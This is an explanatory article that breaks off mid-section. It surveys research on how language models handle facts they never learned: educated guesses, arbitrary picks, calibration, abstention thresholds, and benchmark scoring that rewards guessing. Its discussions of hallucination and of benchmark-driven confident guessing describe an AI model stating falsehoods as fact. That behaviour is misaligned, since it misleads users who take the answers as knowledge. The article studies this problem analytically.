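# Educated guesses and abstention in language models that lack a fact

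## How a language model answers when it lacks the fact

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many people use these models to look up facts, such as who wrote a book, where a scientist came from, or what year a company went bankrupt. Often the model learned the fact from its training text and repeats it in the answer. Sometimes the model never learned the fact, or learned it but cannot retrieve it, and it usually answers anyway.

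That answer is right more often than one might expect, because facts are often linked. Most people with Polish surnames have some connection to Poland, and most people who defended a doctorate in 1950 were born in the 1910s or 1920s. A model that has learned these links can infer a missing fact from the facts around it. On the screen, this educated guess looks the same as a fact the model learned. Researchers disagree about whether a model should offer such guesses and how it should word them, partly because of how the guesses arise.

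### Facts and regularities in the same text

Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The developer collects an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to give a higher probability to each next token in that text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this as density estimation, in which the model approximates the probability distribution that its training text came from.

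A language model learns facts and general patterns through the same training procedure, which doesn't mark which tokens are facts. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" contains some grammar, the pattern that a place or a date follows "was born in", a little evidence about where chemists come from, and one fact about one person. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studied a small version of this mixture. Each training sequence consisted of filler tokens that followed simple statistical rules, with one of 100 arbitrary token pairs inserted to stand in for a fact. A tiny network learned both the rules and the pairs from next-token prediction alone, but on different schedules. When pairs appeared in more varied contexts, the network took longer to recall them perfectly, but it learned the statistical rules of familiar contexts at nearly the same speed. When the contexts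 varied too little, the network could fail completely to recall a pair in contexts where it had not seen that pair.

A language model that has not learned a fact can sometimes guess it from something correlated with it. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to name whichever country they had seen more often. This often works because larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), but it fails for France and Brazil, since France has about three times the mentions and a fifteenth of the area. The models next favored whichever country came first or last in the question, and they started to compare areas only after that, given enough relevant training examples. The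 researchers found the same order of phases in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some phases were missing for some tasks and sizes. The early reliance on statistics is therefore not limited to small models. It also persisted after the small models learned to compare areas, since late in training they still did better on pairs where the right answer was also the more famous country.

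A language model has no equivalent of the empty result a database returns when no record matches. The last step of its computation assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and those probabilities always add up to one. Any question therefore yields a distribution over answers, whether or not the model ever learned the fact. "I don't know" is one of those possible answers, and the model produces it only if training has made it a likely reply in that context.

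### Recall, educated guess, arbitrary pick

Suppose a user asks a model for the nationality, decade of birth and exact birthday of a little-known chemist with an Italian surname who published a few papers in the 1920s. The chemist and the probabilities below are invented for this example.

If the model learned a biography of this person in training, it can answer all three questions by recall, which means producing a fact it learned about a particular person or thing. Otherwise, it can't answer all three in the same way.

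- **Nationality.** The surname is strong evidence. The model gives "Italian" a probability of 0.85 and divides the rest among places such as Switzerland, Argentina and the United States. This is an educated guess, and a good one.
- **Decade of birth.** People who publish chemistry in the 1920s are mostly between their late twenties and their sixties. The 1890s come out on top at 0.45, with the 1880s behind. This is also an educated guess, but more likely wrong than right.
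- **Birthday.** Neither the surname nor the field nor the era bears on it. Each date has a probability of about 1/365, or 0.3%, and whatever date the model prints is an arbitrary pick.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning one that nothing else predicts. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in the autumn. Researchers use the term intrinsic uncertainty for how much a model's answers conflict when someone asks the same question repeatedly. With the probabilities above, ten samples of the chemist's nationality would yield "Italian" eight or nine times, while ten samples of the birthday would probably yield nine or ten different dates.

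Interpretability researchers make similar distinctions. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) distinguish exact fact recall from "heuristics recall", which corresponds to the educated guess, and from guesswork, where a model gives an answer of the right type without any confidence in it. In their example, a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. To collect clean examples of heuristics recall, the researchers used made-up names, since no model can have memorized facts about people who do not exist, and kept only answers that stayed stable when they rephrased the question.

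Researchers re-examined 1,209 statements that the 2019 model GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier work had treated as cases of recall. In 510 of them, the model had probably relied on a heuristic, and in 365, the subject was so obscure that memorization was unlikely. GPT-2 XL is small and old, so we can infer little about current models from these proportions. Still, a right answer is weak evidence that a model had the fact.

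A model's chance of guessing correctly depends on the question. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) sorts questions by whether they are "hard to guess". A person's profession is not hard to guess, because there are relatively few professions and a model can default to a common one. A spouse, an author or a record label is hard to guess because there are so many candidates. The distinction is not sharp, and the chemist's birth decade falls somewhere in between.

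Models can still learn arbitrary facts if the training text repeats them enough. Nothing about France dictates that its capital is Paris, yet models rarely get capitals wrong. They struggle with arbitrary facts that have little coverage, and Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for those that the training text mentions only once. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For recent years, the models could both produce and verify the well-covered facts. They could not fully do both for any year's lottery numbers, which few people write about after the draw.

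### Two ways of lacking a fact

When a strong model guesses at a reasonably prominent fact, it has usually stored the fact but failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to a name or date and asked it to supply the missing detail, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage, in several phrasings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet such models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% even when they could reason first.

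Obscurity reduces recall far more than storage. For Gemini 3 Pro, the storage rate fell from 99.5% on the most-viewed Wikipedia pages to 94.5% on the least-viewed, while recall of the stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. So our chemist's birthplace might be stored in the model's parameters even if the model can't recall it when asked directly. Whether the fact is missing or just can't be recalled, the model has to fall back on what usually goes with an Italian surname.

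Wikipedia is a favorable test, though, because other texts repeat many of its facts. Models more often lack facts that are repeated less. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured recall of scholarly references and found that it rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how often a topic appears in training text. The bottom of the curve is "a floor of templated fabrication," where models produce references with the right form and invented contents. A larger model extends recall to less-cited work but does not improve uniformly at everything.

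Calderon and colleagues also had to account for guessing in their measurements. They switched off step-by-step reasoning when testing storage, because a model that reasons may infer the right answer from other facts. They created a separate category for facts that a model apparently had not stored but got right after reasoning, and they list educated guessing among the possible explanations. The category is small in their data, which is consistent with their having screened out guessable facts.

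### Watching a model learn the pattern before the person

No one knows exactly what a model trained on real text saw about a given person. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How do language models learn facts?* by inventing the people. Their standard population had 64,000 members, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. They generated biographies by filling in sentence templates, 25 for each attribute, and shuffling the sentences, then trained a small model of 44 million parameters on them. For each person, they kept five templates per attribute out of training and tested the model on those, so that it could not succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

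The program drew every attribute at random, independently of the name and of the other attributes, so an Italian surname, for example, didn't help predict a birthplace. The researchers could therefore calculate the best a model could do if it knew the overall statistics but no facts about any individual. There are 100 majors, for instance, so such a model should give each a probability of 1/100. They call this level the no-knowledge baseline and express it as a loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the true answer shrinks (formally, the negative logarithm of that probability). For majors the baseline is ln 100, or about 4.6.

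Training went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned the general distribution of each attribute, and its loss fell to the baseline. In the second, the loss plateaued. The model would complete a sentence about someone's university with a university, but almost never the right one. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the population. In the third phase, the model began to associate attributes with individuals, and its accuracy climbed.

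While its scores stayed flat during the plateau, the model was developing the internal routing that carries information from a person's name to the point where the model predicts the attribute. Early on, it relied mostly on the words that identify the type of attribute ("received their education at") and less on the name. When the researchers restarted training with the routing from a model that had already left the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

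A model on the plateau lacks every individual fact, but its probabilities are about as well calibrated as they could be. It spreads probability across 100 majors because it has no reason to prefer one. The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who did not appear in its training data. Since these people's attributes are random, no model can beat the baseline on them, on average. Shortly after the plateau, as the model started to learn about the people in its training text, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline.

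A model that lacks the fact can have a higher average loss than uniform guessing only if it is overconfident, favoring particular answers without grounds. Suppose it gives one major a probability of 0.5 for a person it has not learned about, and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the remaining 99 majors. If it picks the right major one time in a hundred, its average loss is about 5.2, against 4.6 for a model that gives every major the same probability. Zucchet and colleagues call such overconfident predictions hallucinations, and found that they appeared at the same time as the model's knowledge. They suggest, without testing it, that the model may store names close together and have trouble telling a new name from the ones it has learned.

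In the same data, the model was less confident about people it had not trained on than about people it had, so its confidence gave at least some indication of whether a person had been in its training data. But the researchers could not easily fill the gaps by training it on the missing people afterwards. The further training destroyed much of the model's old knowledge within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people.

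The attributes in this experiment were independent, so it covers recall and arbitrary picks but not educated guesses. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) linked surnames to attributes in similar biographies. When asked about people who were not in the training data, the models gave confident answers that followed this link.

### Abstention and the quality of confidence

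A model that can attach a probability to its answer can use that probability to decide whether to answer or abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Under selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would call the chemist Italian and abstain on the decade and the birthday. If the threshold were lowered to 0.4, it would also give the decade as the 1890s.

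Coverage is the share of questions that a model attempts, and selective risk is the share of those attempts that are wrong. If a model attempts all of 100 questions about obscure chemists and gets 55 right, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 45%. If it then applies a confidence threshold, attempts only 40 of the questions and gets 34 right, its coverage falls to 40% and its selective risk to 15%. The user sees 6 wrong answers instead of 45, but also 21 fewer right ones.

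Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on two distinct properties of the confidence scores, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, across many answers. If a model gives 85% confidence on each of a hundred nationality questions and gets 85 right, it is calibrated at that level; if it gets only 60 right, it is overconfident. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

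*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an extreme example of a hypothetical model whose confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. The model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Because its confidence never varies, any threshold accepts either all of the answers or none of them.

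A second model also gets 60 of 100 questions right. Its confidence is 90% on 50 of the questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but a confidence threshold of 0.5 now keeps only the 50 answers given at 90%, with a selective risk of 10%.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always says "60%" produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, which is chance. The second model scores about 0.81. A model can reach a perfect score of 1 with very poor calibration, for example by putting 51% on every right answer and 49% on every wrong one.

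### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" has two senses in this literature, and some apparent disagreements arise because authors use different ones. In the broad sense, a hallucination is any plausible falsehood, which is how Kalai and colleagues define it in their 2025 analysis. In the narrow sense, it is a falsehood that the model states with confidence. Yona and colleagues argue for the narrow sense, which excludes errors that are suitably hedged. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the 2025 analysis, also includes confidence in its definition, describing hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods".

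Suppose the chemist was Swiss. "The chemist was Italian" is then a hallucination in both senses, while "Probably Italian, judging by the surname" is one only in the broad sense. If the chemist was Italian, the flat statement is not a hallucination in either sense, even though the model had no more evidence for it, because both definitions require the answer to be false.

There are three main views of what the model should do in the chemist example. The first is that it should answer only when its probability of being right is above a threshold, and otherwise abstain. The second is that it should give its best guess and express exactly as much doubt as it has. The third is that it should never present an inference as knowledge, however likely the inference is to be right, so it should say what its answer is based on.

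## The case for answering only above a confidence threshold

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, then at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that a model should answer only when it is confident enough. To explain why models guess, they claim that pretraining produces errors on some kinds of fact even if the training text contains none, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. If they are right, models will keep guessing until developers score wrong answers lower than "I don't know".

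### Why error-free training text still produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that approximates the distribution of text well, which is the goal of pretraining, will make errors wherever it can't tell valid statements from invalid ones. A program could avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything or by reciting random documents from an error-free training set, but either program would approximate that distribution badly.

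Their proof links writing text to the yes-or-no task of deciding whether a plausible text is valid. Half of the examples are valid texts from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to every text. A text counts as valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and as invalid otherwise.

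The model's error rate when it writes text then obeys this inequality:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of examples that the model misclassifies in the yes-or-no task ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of possible errors. For a birthday it is tiny, since there is one right date and 364 wrong ones.
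- **δ** measures miscalibration. Add up the probability that the model gives to all texts above the cutoff, do the same with the training distribution's probabilities for those texts, and take the difference.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at the two kinds of misclassification separately. An error that the model puts above the cutoff makes up 1/(2|E|) of the yes-or-no task, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. Valid texts that the model puts below the cutoff have some total probability m in the training distribution, so they make up m/2 of the task. The model must place a total probability of at least m − δ below the cutoff. Very little of this can go to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

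The chemist's birthday shows how tight the inequality can be. Suppose the date never appeared in training and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies all the valid examples, which make up half the task, and err_iiv is 1/2. Nothing is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7%.

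The inequality matters in practice only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the cutoff, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its training loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment therefore has no such error left at a minimum of the loss.

Later training can break this link. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. A model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ, and Kalai and colleagues don't see this as a problem. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, such errors are inevitable only in models straight out of pretraining.

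### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound from something that one could in principle count. They assume that the right answer to each question is random and has nothing to do with the answer to any other question. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

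err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If sr is 20%, the questions are about birthdays, and there are ten billion training examples, then the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 0.2, so a perfectly calibrated model would err at least 19.3% of the time. Kalai and colleagues omit these corrections from their rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model can be expected to err on at least 20% of birthday facts.

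The share of training facts that appear only once estimates how often a question will concern a fact that is missing from the training data. This method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collection belong to species that the collector has caught only once, then about a fifth of the next catches should be species that are new to the collection.

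Kalai and colleagues also prove that this lower bound is close to the best possible. A method that memorizes every answer it has seen, and otherwise picks uniformly among the possible answers, is perfectly calibrated and has an error rate of about sr.

The result extends an earlier one, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), to cover prompts and abstention. The earlier paper contrasted arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as that 572 is less than 120,523. A model can learn the rules behind systematic facts, so there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong. The paper also found no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned more than once. Models do invent them, though, and the paper suggests limited model capacity as a possible cause. A low singleton rate therefore doesn't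 guarantee good recall, because errors have other sources too.

### Where correlated facts weaken the bound

The proof of the singleton result assumes that the training data carries no information about the missing answers. Kalai and colleagues can therefore treat those answers as if someone drew them at random after training, which means no method can beat chance on them. The assumption holds for birthdays but fails for nationalities, because the chemist's surname, combined with what the model learned in training, is evidence of the missing nationality.

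The more general inequality still applies to nationalities, but it guarantees far fewer errors than for birthdays. If 85 of 100 chemists with Italian surnames were Italian, and there are 50 possible nationalities, a calibrated model gives each chemist a 0.85 probability of being Italian and divides the rest evenly among the other 49 nationalities. It misclassifies about 7.7% of the examples in the yes-or-no task, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 13%, compared with 99.7% for the birthday. The model's actual error rate would be about 28% if it sampled its answers from these probabilities, and 15% if it always said "Italian".

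In a follow-up paper, *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. They assume that everything in the training data is true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. Conversely, they prove that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone can't prevent this as long as the model innovates.

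An educated guess is innovation in this sense, but the result doesn't prove that such guesses are a bad idea, because it relies on an assumption that Das and Srivastava take from Kalai and Vempala. They assume that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, "the chemist was Italian" is no more probable than "the chemist was Peruvian", so educated guesses can't exist. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but clearly wrong for nationalities.

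### Scoring that rewards any guess

The errors originate in pretraining, but developers could use later training to teach models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of benchmarks for the errors that survive. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right. A model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays would get about ten points on average, while a model that answers "I don't know" every time would get zero.

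Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score zero, higher than both, although neither model was told of any such penalty.

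To see how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in mid-2025: the Capabilities leaderboard of HELM (a large evaluation suite), the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Together these used ten benchmarks.

| How the benchmark scores answers | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | None |
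| Equivalence to a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Multiple choice or equivalence to a reference answer | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic checks that the text follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Tests of whether a software fix works | SWE-bench | None |
| A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favor guessing. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to replies that don't help the user solve the problem, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to fair replies with some factual errors. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct.

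The audit is good evidence that the most prominent benchmarks don't reward abstention, but weaker evidence that this causes models to guess at facts about people. Most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics or coding, where a failed attempt often does little harm. HELM also includes tests outside its main leaderboard that accept "I don't know", such as one on social bias where that is often the right answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, algorithms and models, so the scores shape a model's behavior in general. This is plausible, but it is an argument from incentives, and the audit doesn't measure the size of the effect.

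If standard benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining, publishing more hallucination tests won't help much. A developer who teaches a model to abstain may raise its score on one such test but lower it on all the standard benchmarks. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, because a model still scores better by guessing whenever its search finds nothing conclusive.

### Deriving the threshold

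The remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. To get the highest expected score, a model should therefore answer when p is above the confidence threshold t and abstain when it is below. Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining produces the same threshold. If t is 0.75, for instance, a model gets 0.75 points for "I don't know" and should answer only if it has a better than 75% chance of being right.

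Here are the expected scores for the three questions about the chemist.

| Question | p | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.85 | +0.85 | +0.70 | +0.40 | −0.50 |
| Decade of birth | 0.45 | +0.45 | −0.10 | −1.20 | −4.50 |
| Birthday | 1/365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing raises the expected score on all three questions, even the one about the birthday. At a threshold of 0.75, the model should say that the chemist was Italian and abstain on the other two. The rule therefore allows educated guesses. It depends only on the value of p, so the model should give an answer guessed from a surname at 0.85 but withhold one hazily remembered at 0.70.

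The rule also allows less specific answers. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for the ideal of giving the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident. Suppose the model gives the 1890s a probability of 0.45 and the 1880s a probability of 0.35. It can't name a single decade at a threshold of 0.75, but it can say "the 1880s or 1890s", which has a probability of 0.80. This doesn't help with the birthday, since the model would have to list 274 dates to reach the threshold. A benchmark that expects a single decade would also probably mark the vaguer answer wrong.

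Kalai and colleagues credit the rule to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow studied pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it, and derived the best way to trade errors against rejections. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its modern form. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should reject whenever the probability of its most likely answer is at most 1 − c. Setting c to 1 − t gives the rule above.

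### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose applying Chow's rule by stating the penalty for errors in each question. For example, the instructions could be to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, since it will lose 3 points for a mistake. They call this an open rubric. Researchers have often penalized errors when scoring hallucination tests, but they have mostly not told the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues also want developers to add open rubrics to the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, including SWE-bench.

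Some exams for people already work this way. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams deduct points for wrong answers or have done so, as did earlier versions of the SAT and GRE in the United States. Students learn about the deduction from the instructions, so they can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

Stating the penalty also makes comparisons between models fairer. If a test hides the penalty, its ranking depends on whether a model's usual rate of guessing suits the penalty the designers chose. Lower penalties favor models that guess more often. If each question states the penalty, a single model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. A model told there is no penalty should guess every time, and nobody could reasonably call that dishonest. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models this way and found that they abstained more often as the stated threshold rose.

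### Whether the model knows its chances

One objection is that following the rule requires knowing p. Chow's derivation takes the true probabilities as given, but a language model has only estimates of them. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of systems that can decline to answer, that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data. An overconfident model can lose points by following the rule. If it assigns 80% confidence to answers of which only 60% are right, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points each time.

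One reply is that the model doesn't need the exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold p is on. At a threshold of 0.8, the model answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A very crude estimate is therefore enough for the birthday, where it would be far below any sensible threshold, but may not be enough for the nationality, where an estimate of 0.70 instead of 0.85 would change the decision.

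Hendrickx and colleagues note that a confidence score often only needs to rank examples correctly. A developer can test the model on questions with known answers and find the score above which enough of its answers are right. Setting the threshold this way can correct for poor calibration, but not for scores that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues add that a model can assess its limits without being very capable. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The example supports abstention on subjects a model has no knowledge of. Educated guesses are more like the second case, since the model has to assess the strength of partial evidence.

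### Who sets the threshold, and for whom

Somebody also has to choose t, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. For benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues argue convincingly that testers can pick any value, or use several, as long as they state it in the question. The choice is harder for deployed models. In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much. The "net score" that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 deducts one point per error, which implies a threshold of 0.5. Kalai and colleagues consider that better than no penalty but don't think it is right for every question. A made-up capacity limit for an elevator, for example, does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym.

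In principle, the threshold depends on how much the user loses under each outcome. If a right answer involves no loss, the model should answer when p is greater than 1 minus the ratio of the loss from abstaining to the loss from an error. Suppose a historian would need ten minutes to look up the chemist's nationality, and would waste an hour in the wrong archive if the model got it wrong. The threshold is 1 − 10/60, or about 0.83, so the model should give its guess of "Italian" if p is 0.85. If the historian could look it up in five minutes, the threshold would rise to about 0.92 and the model should abstain.

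The same person can therefore need different thresholds on different days, and no single threshold will suit every user. Chow's rule can handle this because the penalty for a rejection can vary from case to case, and an open rubric lets a user state a threshold with each question. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely do so, which makes tests without a stated rubric more realistic. When the user doesn't state a threshold, the model has to use its developer's default or infer from the question how much an error would matter.

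A single threshold causes trouble even when all users weigh wrong answers against abstentions in the same way. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, using one assumes that a model's confidence is equally well calibrated on every kind of input. A language model might be well calibrated on nationalities but overconfident on birth decades, so a threshold of 0.75 would let through too many wrong decades. Developers can set separate thresholds for different kinds of question, which takes more data and computation, or recalibrate the confidence scores so that one threshold works for all of them.

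A simpler way to serve users with different thresholds is to give everyone the guess with its probability and let them decide. Kalai and colleagues are wary of this because some people disregard low-confidence warnings, and they suggest that withholding low-confidence answers may be better in many applications. They also concede that sorting every response into right, wrong or "I don't know" is a deliberate simplification. Their scoring gives "Italian" and "I would guess Italian" the same points, and they would like future evaluations to distinguish them.

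## The case for giving the guess and stating its uncertainty

Supporters of this view think a model that lacks a fact should usually give its best guess, in words that show how unsure it is. One argument comes from philosophers who study how people guess. Another comes from researchers at Google and Tel Aviv University, who studied how many right answers a model has to withhold to avoid giving wrong ones.

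### What makes a guess good

In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) ask the reader to guess which law school Latif, an imaginary student with four offers, will attend. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU.

"Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both sensible guesses. "Not Yale" is a strange one, even though it is more likely to be true than "Yale" (62% against 38%). "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, even though it is slightly more likely to be true than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%). So people don't simply pick the answer most likely to be true, and they are willing to guess something that is probably false.

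Dorst and Mandelkern's explanation is that a guesser trades accuracy against informativeness. "He'll go to one of the four" is certain to be true and useless. "Yale" says much more but is riskier. They give each guess an expected value:

value = P × J^Q

The value of a guess is P × J^Q, where P is the probability that the guess is true, Q is the share of the possible answers that it rules out, and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. A false guess is worth nothing. "Yale" has a probability of 0.38 and rules out three of the four schools, so its value is 0.38 × J^0.75. It is the best guess if J is above 10.25. If J is between 2.80 and 10.25, the best guess is "Yale or Harvard", and if J is lower, the best guess includes three schools or all four. "Not Yale" is never the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" also rules out one school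 and is more likely to be true.

The same formula works for the chemist's decade of birth. Suppose the model gives the 1890s a probability of 0.45, the 1880s 0.35, the 1870s 0.12, the 1860s 0.05 and the 1900s 0.03. For any J between about 2 and 18, the best guess is "the 1880s or 1890s", the same answer the model would give with a confidence threshold of 0.75. In this scheme, the closest option to abstaining is an answer that covers every possibility, which always has a value of 1. A single answer has a higher value whenever P is above 1/J^Q, so putting more weight on informativeness is equivalent to lowering the threshold.

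Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the trade-off but objects to how Dorst and Mandelkern measure informativeness. In his example, Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament and Phil Mickelson has 1%. If enough other competitors share the remaining 1%, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes a better guess than "Woods" under their formula, whatever the value of J.

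This matters for nationalities, because nobody knows how many countries to count. Suppose "Italian" has a probability of 0.85 and "Swiss" 0.05. With 50 possible nationalities, "Italian" beats "Italian or Swiss" if J is above about 17. With 190, J must be above about 52,000. Skipper replaces Q with the logarithm of the number of possible answers divided by the number the guess leaves open. The cutoff is then about 1.09 for any number of countries.

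Neither version rules out guessing the birthday, because Dorst and Mandelkern treat every J from 1 upward as reasonable, and someone with a J above about 371 could name a date. A model could use their theory to find the best guess for a given taste in risk, but not to work out how much risk its user wants.

Dorst and Mandelkern's argument supports offering guesses, but it gives much less support to offering them without a hedge. They suggest that the basic rule of conversation is to say your best guess, and they point out that people often do so flatly, as in "He'll end up at Yale", said of Latif. But everyone in that conversation knows that Latif hasn't decided yet. Someone who asks a model about a dead chemist's nationality is asking about a settled fact, and may reasonably take a flat answer as a report of it. Dorst and Mandelkern also leave room for a stricter kind of assertion that requires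 certainty, and they think listeners can tell from phrases such as "I'd guess" and "surely" how far a guess rests on confidence and how far on a wish to be informative.

### Saying less to be right more often

A model can show doubt by giving a less specific answer. In December 2023, ChatGPT gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 as the birthday of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester. The dates were wrong, but the year was right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, used this example to argue that models often give more detail than their knowledge supports, and that standard tests miss what they do know by accepting only the most detailed answer.

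They built a test of 12,452 questions with about three acceptable answers each. For the author of *The Adding Machine*, for instance, the answers are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". Any of these counts as accurate, but vaguer answers score lower for informativeness. They then had Google's PaLM 2 models answer each question several times, and asked a language model to state what the answers had in common, or to say "I don't know" if they shared nothing meaningful.

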